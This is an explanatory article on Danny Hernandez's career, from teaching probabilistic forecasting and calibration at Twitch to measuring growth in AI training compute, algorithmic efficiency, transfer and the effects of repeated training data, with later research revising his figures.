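# Danny Hernandez's move from data science into measuring AI progress

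## Forecasting at Twitch

Danny Hernandez is an AI researcher and former data scientist, best known for measuring how quickly the computation used to train AI systems grew after 2012 and how quickly algorithms came to need less of it. He joined Twitch, a website where people watch one another play video games, in about 2011, when it was still codenamed Xarth, according to a notice for one of his talks, SF Station's *Build the Future by Predicting it* (2017). He later consulted on forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, then worked on OpenAI's Foresight team before joining Anthropic. Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) introduces him as an early researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

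A forecast, as Hernandez taught it at Twitch, gives the probability that a checkable event will happen by a set date. An example is "There is a 70% chance that 15% of our largest broadcasters will use the feature within eight weeks." People are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often things happen, so that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Someone can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much, for example by giving heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin.

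Hernandez later measured training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (such as additions and multiplications) used to train an AI system. This work was related to his interest in forecasting. In an interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that one of the most reliable ways to forecast is to assume that a measured trend will continue and have some idea of what would stop it.

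### From user records to forecasts

Hernandez started at Twitch as an analyst, trying to understand what users did and why. He led the mobile team for a while, managed projects and engineers, and learned software engineering, which he had known little about when he arrived. Then he became a data scientist. Drew Harry, the director of Twitch's science team, explained to Bierly (2016) in *How Does the Data Science Team Work at Twitch?* that some of the company's data scientists built algorithms that became products, while others helped product managers make decisions. Hernandez did a little machine learning but mostly belonged to the second group, using data on what users did to help the company decide what to do next.

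*Recently Watched* (Hernandez, 2015) describes one such case. Twitch kept putting off a feature that would show viewers the channels they had recently watched. Hernandez spent a day querying six weeks of viewing records and found that 52% of viewing already went to each user's five most recently watched channels that were live. Users' top five followed channels accounted for 30%. He shared the figures, and within a week colleagues were planning an experiment. Over two weeks, viewers who had the feature watched 1.1% more minutes than a control group. Hernandez called it his biggest win of 2015.

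Nobody in that story had to commit to a number beforehand. Harry's team came close with its habit of asking colleagues what result they expected from an analysis and what they would do if the opposite turned up. Hernandez went further after reading two books and attending a workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques. *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes people who predict world events unusually well. Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* is about putting numbers on business questions that seem hard to quantify. Hernandez said in 2020 that the reading gave him permission to ask what he had wanted to ask all along. When a product manager said that a feature would raise revenue by 10%, he could ask how likely the manager thought that was. He began sitting down with colleagues to help them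 answer. He estimated that the share of his meetings that were good rose from about half to about 90%.

### The one-hour session

Hernandez published the method in two posts on Twitch's blog on 24 October 2016. *Why I'm Teaching Twitch to Predict the Future* made the case for it, and *Flash Forecasting* explained how to use it. Data Science Weekly's *Issue 153* (2016) featured the first post, including his remark that this was "the most exciting work I've ever done".

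A session takes an hour at most and needs a facilitator and the leader of a project. They pick something the leader is excited about that has not yet launched, and agree on an observable result that would count as success. Hernandez capped this step at twenty minutes, because people can argue about metrics for weeks. The facilitator then asks how surprised the leader would be to miss the goal, and keeps making the goal smaller until a miss would surprise the leader. By Hernandez's rule of thumb, "I'd be surprised" means between 60 and 80% sure, and the leader picks the number that feels right.

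Next the leader briefly writes down their reasons so they can recall them later. The facilitator waits until this is done before trying to shift the estimate by bringing up other evidence and the outside view, meaning how often similar projects at the company have succeeded at that level. The leader can then revise the estimate and, if there is time, add a forecast for a bigger, less likely success. Hernandez found that two or three forecasts described the possible payoffs of most projects well enough.

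In an invented example, a leader is building an alert that tells viewers when a favourite channel goes live, and she hopes that 20% of weekly viewers will switch it on within ten weeks. She wouldn't be surprised to miss that target, or even 12%, but she would be surprised to miss 8%. She is 75% confident that adoption will reach at least 8%, but lowers this to 65% when the facilitator points out that only five of the last ten comparable features reached that level in ten weeks. She also gives adoption a 20% chance of reaching at least 15%. Together, her forecasts imply a 35% chance that adoption will end below 8% and a 45% chance that it will land between 8% and 15%. Ten weeks later, adoption is 11%, above the first threshold but below the second, and she checks her notes to see which of her reasons held up.

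A single result like this is weak evidence about her calibration. Hernandez suggested that forecasters check whether at least three out of five of their 70% predictions come true, but that is a loose test. A perfectly calibrated person would fail it about 16% of the time, and someone whose 70% predictions come true only half the time would still pass it half the time.

Hernandez also told facilitators to show the forecast to the leader's team and manager, who could say within seconds whether it seemed too high or too low. Vague goals were the biggest obstacle he met, because no one can observe something like "moving the needle." Some leaders worried that colleagues would hold a failed forecast against them. He agreed that this was a fair concern, because people blame the weather forecaster when it rains after a 10% forecast, even though that should happen one time in ten. When people said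 they lacked the evidence to make a prediction, he replied that the company was already pursuing the plan on whatever evidence it had.

The real case Hernandez described most fully was auto host, a feature that lets offline broadcasters show other people's channels on their own pages. He told the story in *How our company learned to make better predictions about everything* (Hernandez, 2017), a Harvard Business Review article that Low (2017) reposted as *How Organizations Can Learn To Make Better Predictions*. Hernandez wanted the feature but had no authority to order it. He forecast a 70% chance that 15% of Twitch's partners, its most influential broadcasters, would be using it within eight weeks. The lead engineer was 70% confident of building it in eight engineering weeks. These estimates of value and cost helped Hernandez win over the people whose support he needed. Once he had a team,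 he asked its members and his executive mentor for their own odds of reaching the goal, and they gave 75%, 70% and 50%. The head of partnerships thought that launching at TwitchCon, the company's convention, would improve the chances by 10%, which persuaded the team that it was the right time to launch.

Hernandez (2016) reported in *Auto host, get on this train!* that 1,000 partners had set up auto host in a little under four weeks. By May 2017, more than half of all partners were using it. The article does not give the share at eight weeks, which is needed to check the forecast. Hernandez also chose to write about a success he had championed. The article does show how someone without authority at the company could use numbers to present colleagues with a claim they could dispute.

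### Training on the company's own numbers

Hernandez had to be in the room for sessions like these, and Twitch had about a thousand employees. Hubbard's book describes calibration training, in which people estimate facts they do not know and see the answers immediately. Hernandez made a version in a day, using figures he already knew. The questions covered the average number of people watching Twitch at once during the previous year, the growth in viewing in 2016, and the share of viewing on mobile devices. For each question, staff gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer.

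Under the article's scoring rule, four hits out of five meant good calibration, fewer meant overconfidence, and five meant the ranges were too wide. Five questions are too few to judge this, because a perfectly calibrated person would get all five about a third of the time. The article also cites Hubbard's finding that calibration takes about seventy questions, and Hernandez later spoke of two or three hours of practice.

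Most calibration quizzes use trivia, such as the age at which a famous person died. Hernandez thought that these appealed only to people who already liked the idea of forecasting. In 2020 he guessed that perhaps 90% of people are sceptical when they first hear about it, because probabilities do not seem real to them, they expect a lot of work, or they are afraid. People who start by forecasting their own projects could take two years of being wrong to learn that they are overconfident. The quiz at Twitch avoided both problems by using the company's own figures. Staff had ignored the same numbers in past reports but became very interested when they had to guess them, and they learned facts they could use in meetings. The quiz was also anonymous, so nobody had to be embarrassed by a bad start.

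The quick answers probably matter too. In two experiments on memory, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that people became better calibrated when they predicted their own performance and then got feedback. Predicting without feedback did not significantly reduce their bias.

### Did it make anyone more accurate?

Hernandez recalled in 2020 that about 100 of the roughly 1,000 staff took the training within a day, and that 97% of them said they would recommend it to a colleague. According to the 2017 article, over 200 people had taken it and 96% would recommend it. That is a remarkable reception for an optional quiz about probability, but the recommendation rate measures whether people liked the training, and people who try something on its first day are likely to be keen.

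The other evidence from Twitch is also self-reported. Hernandez wrote in 2016 that everyone who had put in at least five hours felt they had improved by 5 to 10% when they looked back over their predictions. His post opens with a similar forecast, made with 70% confidence, that readers who practice for 20 hours over six months will "evaluate" themselves as 10% better. None of these figures compares the accuracy of trained and untrained staff.

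For that he relied on Tetlock, citing an improvement of 10% in the blog posts and of over 14% in the article. The research paper, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), reports a slightly smaller improvement. In a controlled test over four years of forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which in its simplest form averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). This is solid evidence that brief training can help, but the training was different from Hernandez's. It consisted of lessons on base rates, statistical models and common biases, or on thinking through scenarios (Collins, *Better forecasting*), so the result doesn't show how well a quiz about Twitch's viewing figures works.

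Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, ran a closer test, using the commercial course sold by Hubbard's own firm. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts answered questions about city populations before and after taking it. Some questions asked for a range with 90% confidence, and others asked for a true-or-false answer with a probability. The analysts began overconfident on the ranges and improved a great deal, but they began underconfident on the true-or-false questions and became more so after the course. Those who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered people's confidence, without making them better at sensing when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but its results are hard to explain if calibration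 is a general skill.

This matters for Twitch because the quiz answers were ranges, while a flash forecast is the probability that something will happen. Practice with ranges may do little to improve flash forecasts. Lower confidence might still have helped, since Hernandez found most beginners too optimistic about their projects, but it would harm anyone who was already cautious.

His choice of subject matter has better support. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, gave petroleum engineering students calibration training on general knowledge questions. The share of their 80% confidence ranges that contained the true answer rose from 42% to about 60%. On petroleum engineering questions, the share was only about 50%, no better than in the untrained group. The study had only 54 participants, and its comparisons gave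 conflicting results on whether a little of the benefit carried over.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023) offers evidence on the other side. In the study, 153 business students forecast upcoming college football games over 11 weeks, and under half an hour of generic training modestly improved both their calibration and their accuracy. Some carry-over therefore seems possible, but the result doesn't justify expecting much. In 2020, Hernandez said the research he most wanted to see was a study that trained people on ten topics in different orders and tested whether someone calibrated in three of them is calibrated in all.

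### The forecast about forecasting

In October 2016 Hernandez gave an 80% chance that Twitch would have a full forecasting culture within two years. He pictured a company that used its leaders' predictions to set priorities, where a new employee could compare two years of those predictions with the outcomes and see that the leaders had foresight. By the standards of his own method, this was a weak forecast because it had a date and a probability but no agreed way to measure whether it had come true.

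In 2020 he gave a more modest account, telling Koehler and colleagues that the training had taken people from no interest in forecasting to making forecasts "somewhat comfortably", and that some turned out to be good at it. He had considered trying to spread the practice to other businesses, but it "looked like a long, slow thing". He said the experience was still too unpleasant for most newcomers, who make a few predictions, wait a long time to learn how they did, and worry about being wrong. He expected forecasting to catch on, if at all, through start-ups that adopted it early and grew large enough for others to copy. He also acknowledged that many organisations do very well without making any predictions.

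## The move to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy already wanted its staff to make forecasts and was planning its own calibration training. Hernandez advised on the design of the training and helped some programme officers, the staff who recommend grants, make their first forecasts. He told Koehler and colleagues that the work came about in the usual way, by talking to people who shared his interest.

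Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, then persuaded Hernandez to start forecasting AI progress. Hernandez recalled in his Clearer Thinking interview that Karnofsky argued this was the most good anyone could do in forecasting. Hernandez offered to spend two days a week on it, Karnofsky said it should be three, and Hernandez agreed.

Hernandez was easy to persuade. He had grown up on science fiction and agreed with arguments that AI would matter a lot, but had seen no way to act on them. His friend Tom Brown, who later worked at OpenAI, had talked him into taking online courses and reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that surpasses human intelligence. Karnofsky later repeated his pitch on stage at EA Global, a conference for people looking for the most effective ways to do good, and Hernandez felt that Karnofsky was speaking directly to him. At Twitch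 he had mostly been excited about making something big, and had been less sure how much good it did.

Hernandez placed the conversation "around 2016" and said he did the work for "AI and Compute", his measurement of training compute, a few months after he began working on AI. OpenAI published that work in May 2018, so either he began after 2016 or the gap was longer than he remembered.

### Why AI, and why a laboratory

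Hernandez wanted to improve decisions at the highest level he could reach. He told Koehler that forecasting AI looked more tractable and impactful than spreading forecasting through businesses, because it was "obviously working" and people were very interested. As at Twitch, this is evidence of demand but not of accuracy. Demand still mattered for his purpose, because forecasts can improve decisions only if people read them.

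Hernandez joined a laboratory to get access to experts. He thought of their time as the scarcest input to a forecast, and AI researchers' time was especially hard to get. An outsider has to learn enough of the field to ask questions that experts enjoy thinking about, so that each conversation is worth their time. A colleague has many more chances to ask.

To test whether he had used that time well, Hernandez tried to summarise an expert's view until the expert agreed that the summary was basically right. People call this an ideological Turing test, because the person taking it tries to describe a view as well as someone who holds it. In the original test, proposed by Alan Turing, a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation.

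The test is useful because experts disagree, and urgent decisions leave little time to see whose predictions come true. Hernandez weighted each expert's view by how likely it was to be right. Suppose one researcher's view implies a 60% chance that AI will master some task within five years, and another's implies 10%. A forecaster who weights the first view at 40% and the second at 60% arrives at a 30% chance. Swapping the weights gives 40%. Someone who can't reconstruct both arguments has little basis for choosing between those weights, and may later regret a decision based on an argument they never understood.

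Passing the test doesn't show that the expert is right. Drawing most of one's experts from a single laboratory is also risky, because people who choose to work there may expect faster progress than other researchers do. However, Hernandez also presented the opposing view in the 2020 interview. He thought the best argument that AI progress was slow was that researchers were mostly measuring progress on problems that weren't the most important ones, and he encouraged listeners to give that view some weight.

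### A job that nobody advertised

OpenAI never wrote a description of the job Hernandez took. He had begun thinking about AI forecasts while working with Open Philanthropy, and he "started trying to do this job". He met someone at OpenAI, they talked more and more often, and that person became his manager.

By 2020 Hernandez was a research scientist on the Foresight team, one of several safety teams at OpenAI. Most of its members were former physicists. Two had been theorists, and a third, Tom Henighan, had been an experimentalist and now did more of the engineering. Hernandez thought this background shaped the team's work. Most machine-learning researchers were trying to beat the best score on some task, while his colleagues wanted to understand why systems improved and where the field was heading.

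One of their projects developed a way to predict how many computers can usefully train a system at once. Another showed that language models improved smoothly and predictably as they grew. Hernandez's own work studied trends in compute and algorithms across the whole field.

The team wanted to inform policymakers, companies, researchers choosing what to study, and people deciding whether to work on AI, so it published technical papers and also blog posts that any decision-maker could follow. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, was urging governments to measure AI progress themselves, and the team hoped to give them good examples. The team also took on measurements that Hernandez thought governments would struggle to make.

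Koehler asked whether safety research was really separate from research that makes AI more capable. Hernandez replied that better predictions help with both, and that what matters is how much effort goes into each. His answer fairly describes the Foresight team's work, but it also means the team's findings could help people who only wanted to build stronger systems.

### How much does earlier learning help?

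Hernandez and his colleagues saw three main drivers of AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. By 2020 he had worked on measuring the first two. He was also interested in how much data AI systems needed, because some had to play thousands of human lifetimes' worth of a game to master it, while some real problems have only ten or a hundred examples.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much less data a model needs when it has first learned something else. Hernandez led the project and did most of the experiments, analysis and writing. The team trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models trained only on Python. Others trained first on ordinary text (pre-training) and then on Python (fine-tuning). A third group pre-trained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages.

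With a fixed amount of Python, the models that saw nothing else eventually stopped improving as they got bigger. The pre-trained models kept improving. To put a number on the advantage, the team worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pre-training. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

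D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The team fitted the other three numbers to the results:

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For models pre-trained on text, making the model ten times bigger multiplies the data transferred by about 2.4 (10^0.38). Ten times more Python multiplies it by only 1.5 (10^0.18), so it takes roughly a hundred times more Python to get the same effect as the bigger model.

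For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 142 million characters transferred, or some 475 times the Python it was trained on. The team's figure for this case was closer to 1,000 times. That gap is tolerable in a formula that covers such a wide range of models, but it shows that the estimates are rough.

Adding other programming languages to the pre-training raised k about elevenfold. It also lowered α, so the data transferred grew more slowly as the model saw more Python. Hernandez and colleagues proposed that α measures how close the pre-training data is to the fine-tuning data, with a smaller value meaning closer. Because β was the same in both cases, they thought it depended on the type of model and on what the model was learning. Two cases with the same target are weak evidence for either idea.

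They checked whether Python in the "ordinary text" could explain the result. The largest models performed as if they had already seen an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of their text. If hidden Python were the cause, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount. It rose 4.5-fold instead, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the non-Python text.

The formula fails when there is a lot of Python data. In that case, small models did better without pre-training. The team called this problem ossification because the pre-trained models seemed unable to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes a similar loss of adaptability after too much pre-training.

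Later work confirmed that pre-training saves data but found that the amount varies widely, so the exponents for text and Python are not general constants. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fine-tuned one model on five datasets and estimated how much of the difficulty would remain after unlimited pre-training. The estimates ranged from 0.17 for mathematics papers to 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2021 formula to models that read electrocardiograms. Pre-training saved data on all six tasks, but β was negative, meaning bigger models saved less.

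### The cost of repeating data

Hernandez moved to Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, between that paper and his next major one. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues studied what happens when a model is trained on some of the same text many times. This repetition is often accidental, because web pages get copied, but developers sometimes repeat their best sources deliberately so that a model learns more from them. Hernandez again led the project and did most of the work.

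Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main experiment, 90% of these were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small sample. The team varied the size of the sample and hence the number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the sample was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times. It then did about as well as a normally trained model half its size.

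Fewer repeats of a larger sample did less damage, and so did many more repeats of a tiny one. Hernandez and colleagues suggested an explanation based on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and memorised text has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data and becomes as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly below 2.0, so training can lead the model to memorise even though it gets worse at new text. The damage peaks between the two extremes because a large sample with few repeats is too hard to memorise, while a tiny sample takes up little of the model's capacity.

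The team also tested how well models could copy text by repeating the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book eleven times and measuring how well a model predicted it. When just 3% of the training data was repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied as badly as models a third of their size. Their general performance fell much less, by the equivalent of at most a 15% cut in size. The repeated data also damaged induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier example of a pattern and continue it the same way.

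Hernandez suspected that repetition might explain the ossification he had seen in 2021. The team found a large effect only with extreme amounts of repetition, and they called this "medium causal evidence".

They also extrapolated their trend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which implied that training such models on the same data just twice would noticeably harm them. They warned that the extrapolation assumed every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, when in practice larger models train on more. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this caution with evidence that, when training data grows in proportion to the model, a number of repeats that is safe for a small model is probably safe for a larger one.

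In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found that each extra pass through the data did more harm than the last, especially in large models trained on little unique data. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a model's parameters small, cut the harm by about 70%. Hernandez's team had not tested it. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), developers can reuse scarce data 15 to 20 times if they mix it with plenty of general data.

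### Turning to alignment

By August 2023, Hernandez was focusing on alignment research. He told Clearer Thinking that alignment meant giving models values that people like, or making sure that a model is "a good egg". He used a separate term, alignment science, for measuring how far anyone has succeeded.

The trends he had measured were part of his motivation. He thought they justified at least a 10% chance that, within about ten years, AI could do the job of everyone at his company, including his own, at least as well as they could. If such systems then did AI research, he expected them to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had, but in five or ten years.

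He also said he tried to speed up safety work more than capabilities work, which affected what he would discuss. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked whether developers would run out of text to train on, Hernandez said he didn't think this was the most likely reason for progress to stall. He was reluctant to speculate about solutions because solving a data shortage would be so valuable to anyone building more capable models. Fifteen months earlier, he had published a detailed study of what goes wrong when developers reuse training data.

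## How Hernandez measured AI progress

Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that AI progress was one of the fuzzier things he had tried to measure. A company wants profit, which its accountants can calculate from revenue and costs, but AI has no measure so closely tied to what people care about. Researchers usually report scores on standard tests called benchmarks, but these differ in units and difficulty. Hernandez instead looked for inputs he could count. He started with compute because it was the easiest to count of the three drivers his team had identified.

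### Counting compute

Hernandez made the first measurement with Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. It would have grown only sevenfold under Moore's law, the long-term trend of computing hardware becoming about twice as good for its price every two years.

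The main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with a 2012 network that recognised objects in photographs and ends with a system that taught itself the board game Go. Each point shows the compute used in a single training run. Amodei and Hernandez thought this number was more likely than the speed of one chip or the size of a data centre to track how powerful the best models were. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate.

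Where they could, they counted the operations directly. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion steps to process an image, each a multiplication and an addition. Training took about three times as much work as just running the network, because the network also had to be adjusted after each batch of images. It went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

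For papers that left out these details, they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their capacity. For AlexNet, which had trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, the two methods agreed to within about 10%.

They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly matters for a trend this steep. If the true increase were three times smaller or larger, the doubling time would still be between about 3.1 and 3.7 months.

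OpenAI later added results going back to 1959. Compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and then began growing about tenfold a year. Hernandez credited AlexNet with the change, because it easily beat systems that experts had built by hand and gave people a reason to pay for larger experiments. He thought compute grew faster than the number of researchers because training a researcher takes years, while graphics cards were already plentiful in gaming machines and cloud data centres.

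In 2023 Hernandez split the roughly 300,000-fold increase into two parts for Clearer Thinking. Spending contributed a factor of about 37,000 and better hardware a factor of about 8. The extra spending helped only because researchers had learned to make many chips work on one model at once. The split matters for anyone extending the trend, because hardware had been improving steadily for decades but spending cannot grow that fast for long. He estimated that growth in spending on the largest models had already slowed from about eightfold a year to between twofold and fourfold.

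Hernandez thought the compute trend was a modest reason to expect faster progress, and accepted that people with different starting beliefs could interpret it differently. He was more confident about what it meant for governments. He thought university researchers were falling so far behind companies that they could no longer check the companies' work. "I want academics to have particle accelerators too," he told Koehler, by which he meant that governments should give them large amounts of compute.

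### Counting better algorithms

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) studied how well researchers use compute, which a count of operations does not show. They chose a fixed task and measured how much the compute needed to do it had fallen. Computer scientists judge sorting methods in a similar way, by how many steps each one takes to sort a list.

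Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network matched AlexNet when the right label was among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. They took public versions of well-known networks and trained them from scratch on the same photographs, mostly with the suggested settings, and stopped counting compute once a network reached the target. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection.

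Better data couldn't explain the savings, since every network learned from the same images. Faster chips couldn't either, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations instead of hours or dollars. These were the networks that set a new record for efficiency:

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
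| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet, for example, used more compute per pass than AlexNet but needed so few passes that it used less compute in total. By 2019 the total compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over the period. The figure of 25 in Hernandez's 2020 interview comes from the same trend, measured only to 2018 to match the years of the compute study.

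Researchers' choices about method can change the result a lot. AlexNet's designers trained it for 90 passes, but it was almost as accurate after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the later networks adjusted during training, which often made them look two to four times more efficient. The change was fair, because the usual settings were designed for the end of training and held the networks back early on.

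The trend held when they raised the target to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015. The compute needed to reach it halved about every 17 months. Gains in other areas were faster. In translation, the transformer, a network design, used 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier. OpenAI's post on the study, "AI and Efficiency", also reports an eightfold gain in Go within a year and a fivefold gain in the video game Dota 2 within three months. Those two gains came from single research groups improving their own recent systems, so they are weak evidence of the whole field's long-run pace.

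### Effective compute

The two studies use the same unit, so their results can be combined. By 2018 researchers had more compute, and each operation did more. Hernandez and Brown called the combination effective compute, and estimated its growth in the largest experiments from 2012 to 2018 as:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

Someone using only 2012 methods and bigger models would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 experiment to match the largest 2018 experiment. OpenAI compared adjusting for better methods to adjusting for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute achieved more in later years.

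Spending contributed about 15 of the 23 doublings in that total, algorithms between four and five, and hardware three. Hernandez took a while to work out how to combine the trends, and the result changed his mind about their importance. He had seen that people could conclude from "AI and Compute" that only compute mattered. But if the factors multiply, a doubling from better algorithms contributes as much as a doubling from more chips.

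Hernandez and Brown described this calculation as more speculative than the rest of their paper. The factor of 25 comes from small image networks, while the largest experiments of 2018 involved games and language. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that efficiency improved at least as much in those areas.

### A floor, and the case for slow progress

Hernandez thought the true figure was larger, and told Koehler that 25 was "more like a floor". His main reason was that the method starts counting only after somebody has shown that a task is possible. It leaves out AlexNet's big advance over earlier systems because AlexNet is the starting point. Hernandez and Brown guessed that if researchers had simply scaled up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, it could have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. Some older methods might never have matched AlphaGo with any amount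 of compute.

This is a good argument that the method misses something important, but how much it misses is a guess. The method is also biased in the other direction, because Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where everyone agreed there had been a lot of progress. They said they might find only small gains on other important tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning. The figure of 25 is therefore a plausible minimum for popular tasks, but not for all of AI. It also leaves out the compute used in failed experiments and in automated searches for better designs, one of which produced EfficientNet.

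A more basic problem is that effective compute is still an input. Koehler asked whether exponentially growing inputs might be producing only steady progress. Hernandez replied that nobody can say whether progress is linear without first choosing its units. He suggested economic value, which he thought had grown exponentially. His example was that neural networks earned almost nothing in 2008 but were improving Google's search results by 2020. He also suggested investment, but agreed with Koehler that it was close to being an input itself.

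By 2023, Hernandez thought language models had just crossed a threshold of usefulness, as voice recognition had before them. Voice recognition had improved gradually for years while users found it frustrating, and then at about 95% accuracy it became good enough for products like Amazon's Alexa. On this view, a smooth rise in effective compute can produce a sudden jump in usefulness, but people can't tell from the curve in advance where the jump will come.

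Hernandez gave some weight to the case for slow progress. Breakthroughs as important as the transformer seemed to arrive only every several years, so if the most important problems still need many of them, solutions are a long way off, however quickly researchers improve at tasks they can already do.

To test part of this argument, Hernandez suggested that researchers compare pairs of results from different years and say which was more impressive, as Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen had done for other sciences. He thought such a study might well find a constant rate of major advances. He also recommended asking whether any new evidence supported this view or the view that progress was faster.

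### How later researchers revised the figures

Most later estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are higher than the original. Hernandez said in 2023 that newer work on images had found that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 9 to 12 months, instead of every 16. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed halving about every eight months.

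In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where a gain that large could have come from. They built small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

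They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gave a much bigger total:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
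| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 3,360 |

The first two account for 88% of the total when measured in doublings. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues give a higher total of 6,930 but attribute a similar share to gains that depend on scale. By either estimate, a few big changes explain much of the progress that had seemed to come from a steady series of inventions.

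These findings complicate the effective-compute calculation, which treats compute and algorithms as separate factors. If a better algorithm gives its full benefit only in large training runs, then some of its measured gain comes from more compute, and algorithmic progress would also slow if compute stopped growing. The same effect could strengthen Hernandez's argument that 25 was a minimum, because he measured it at AlexNet's small scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues did not test image networks.

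They also showed that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over a plain transformer. Hernandez's trend has a similar limitation because it measures progress since AlexNet.

The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, as Ho noted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. He was equally critical of his own 2024 estimate, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Relaxing that assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

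Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Hernandez's original trend was 1.7-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because Ho included better training data, which he thought was responsible for much of the gain, and the further training that models receive after learning to predict text. Hernandez had deliberately kept the data fixed. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, kept data and model size fixed and found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year, close to Hernandez's rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes the later training and gives 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025.

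### Measuring progress in late 2026

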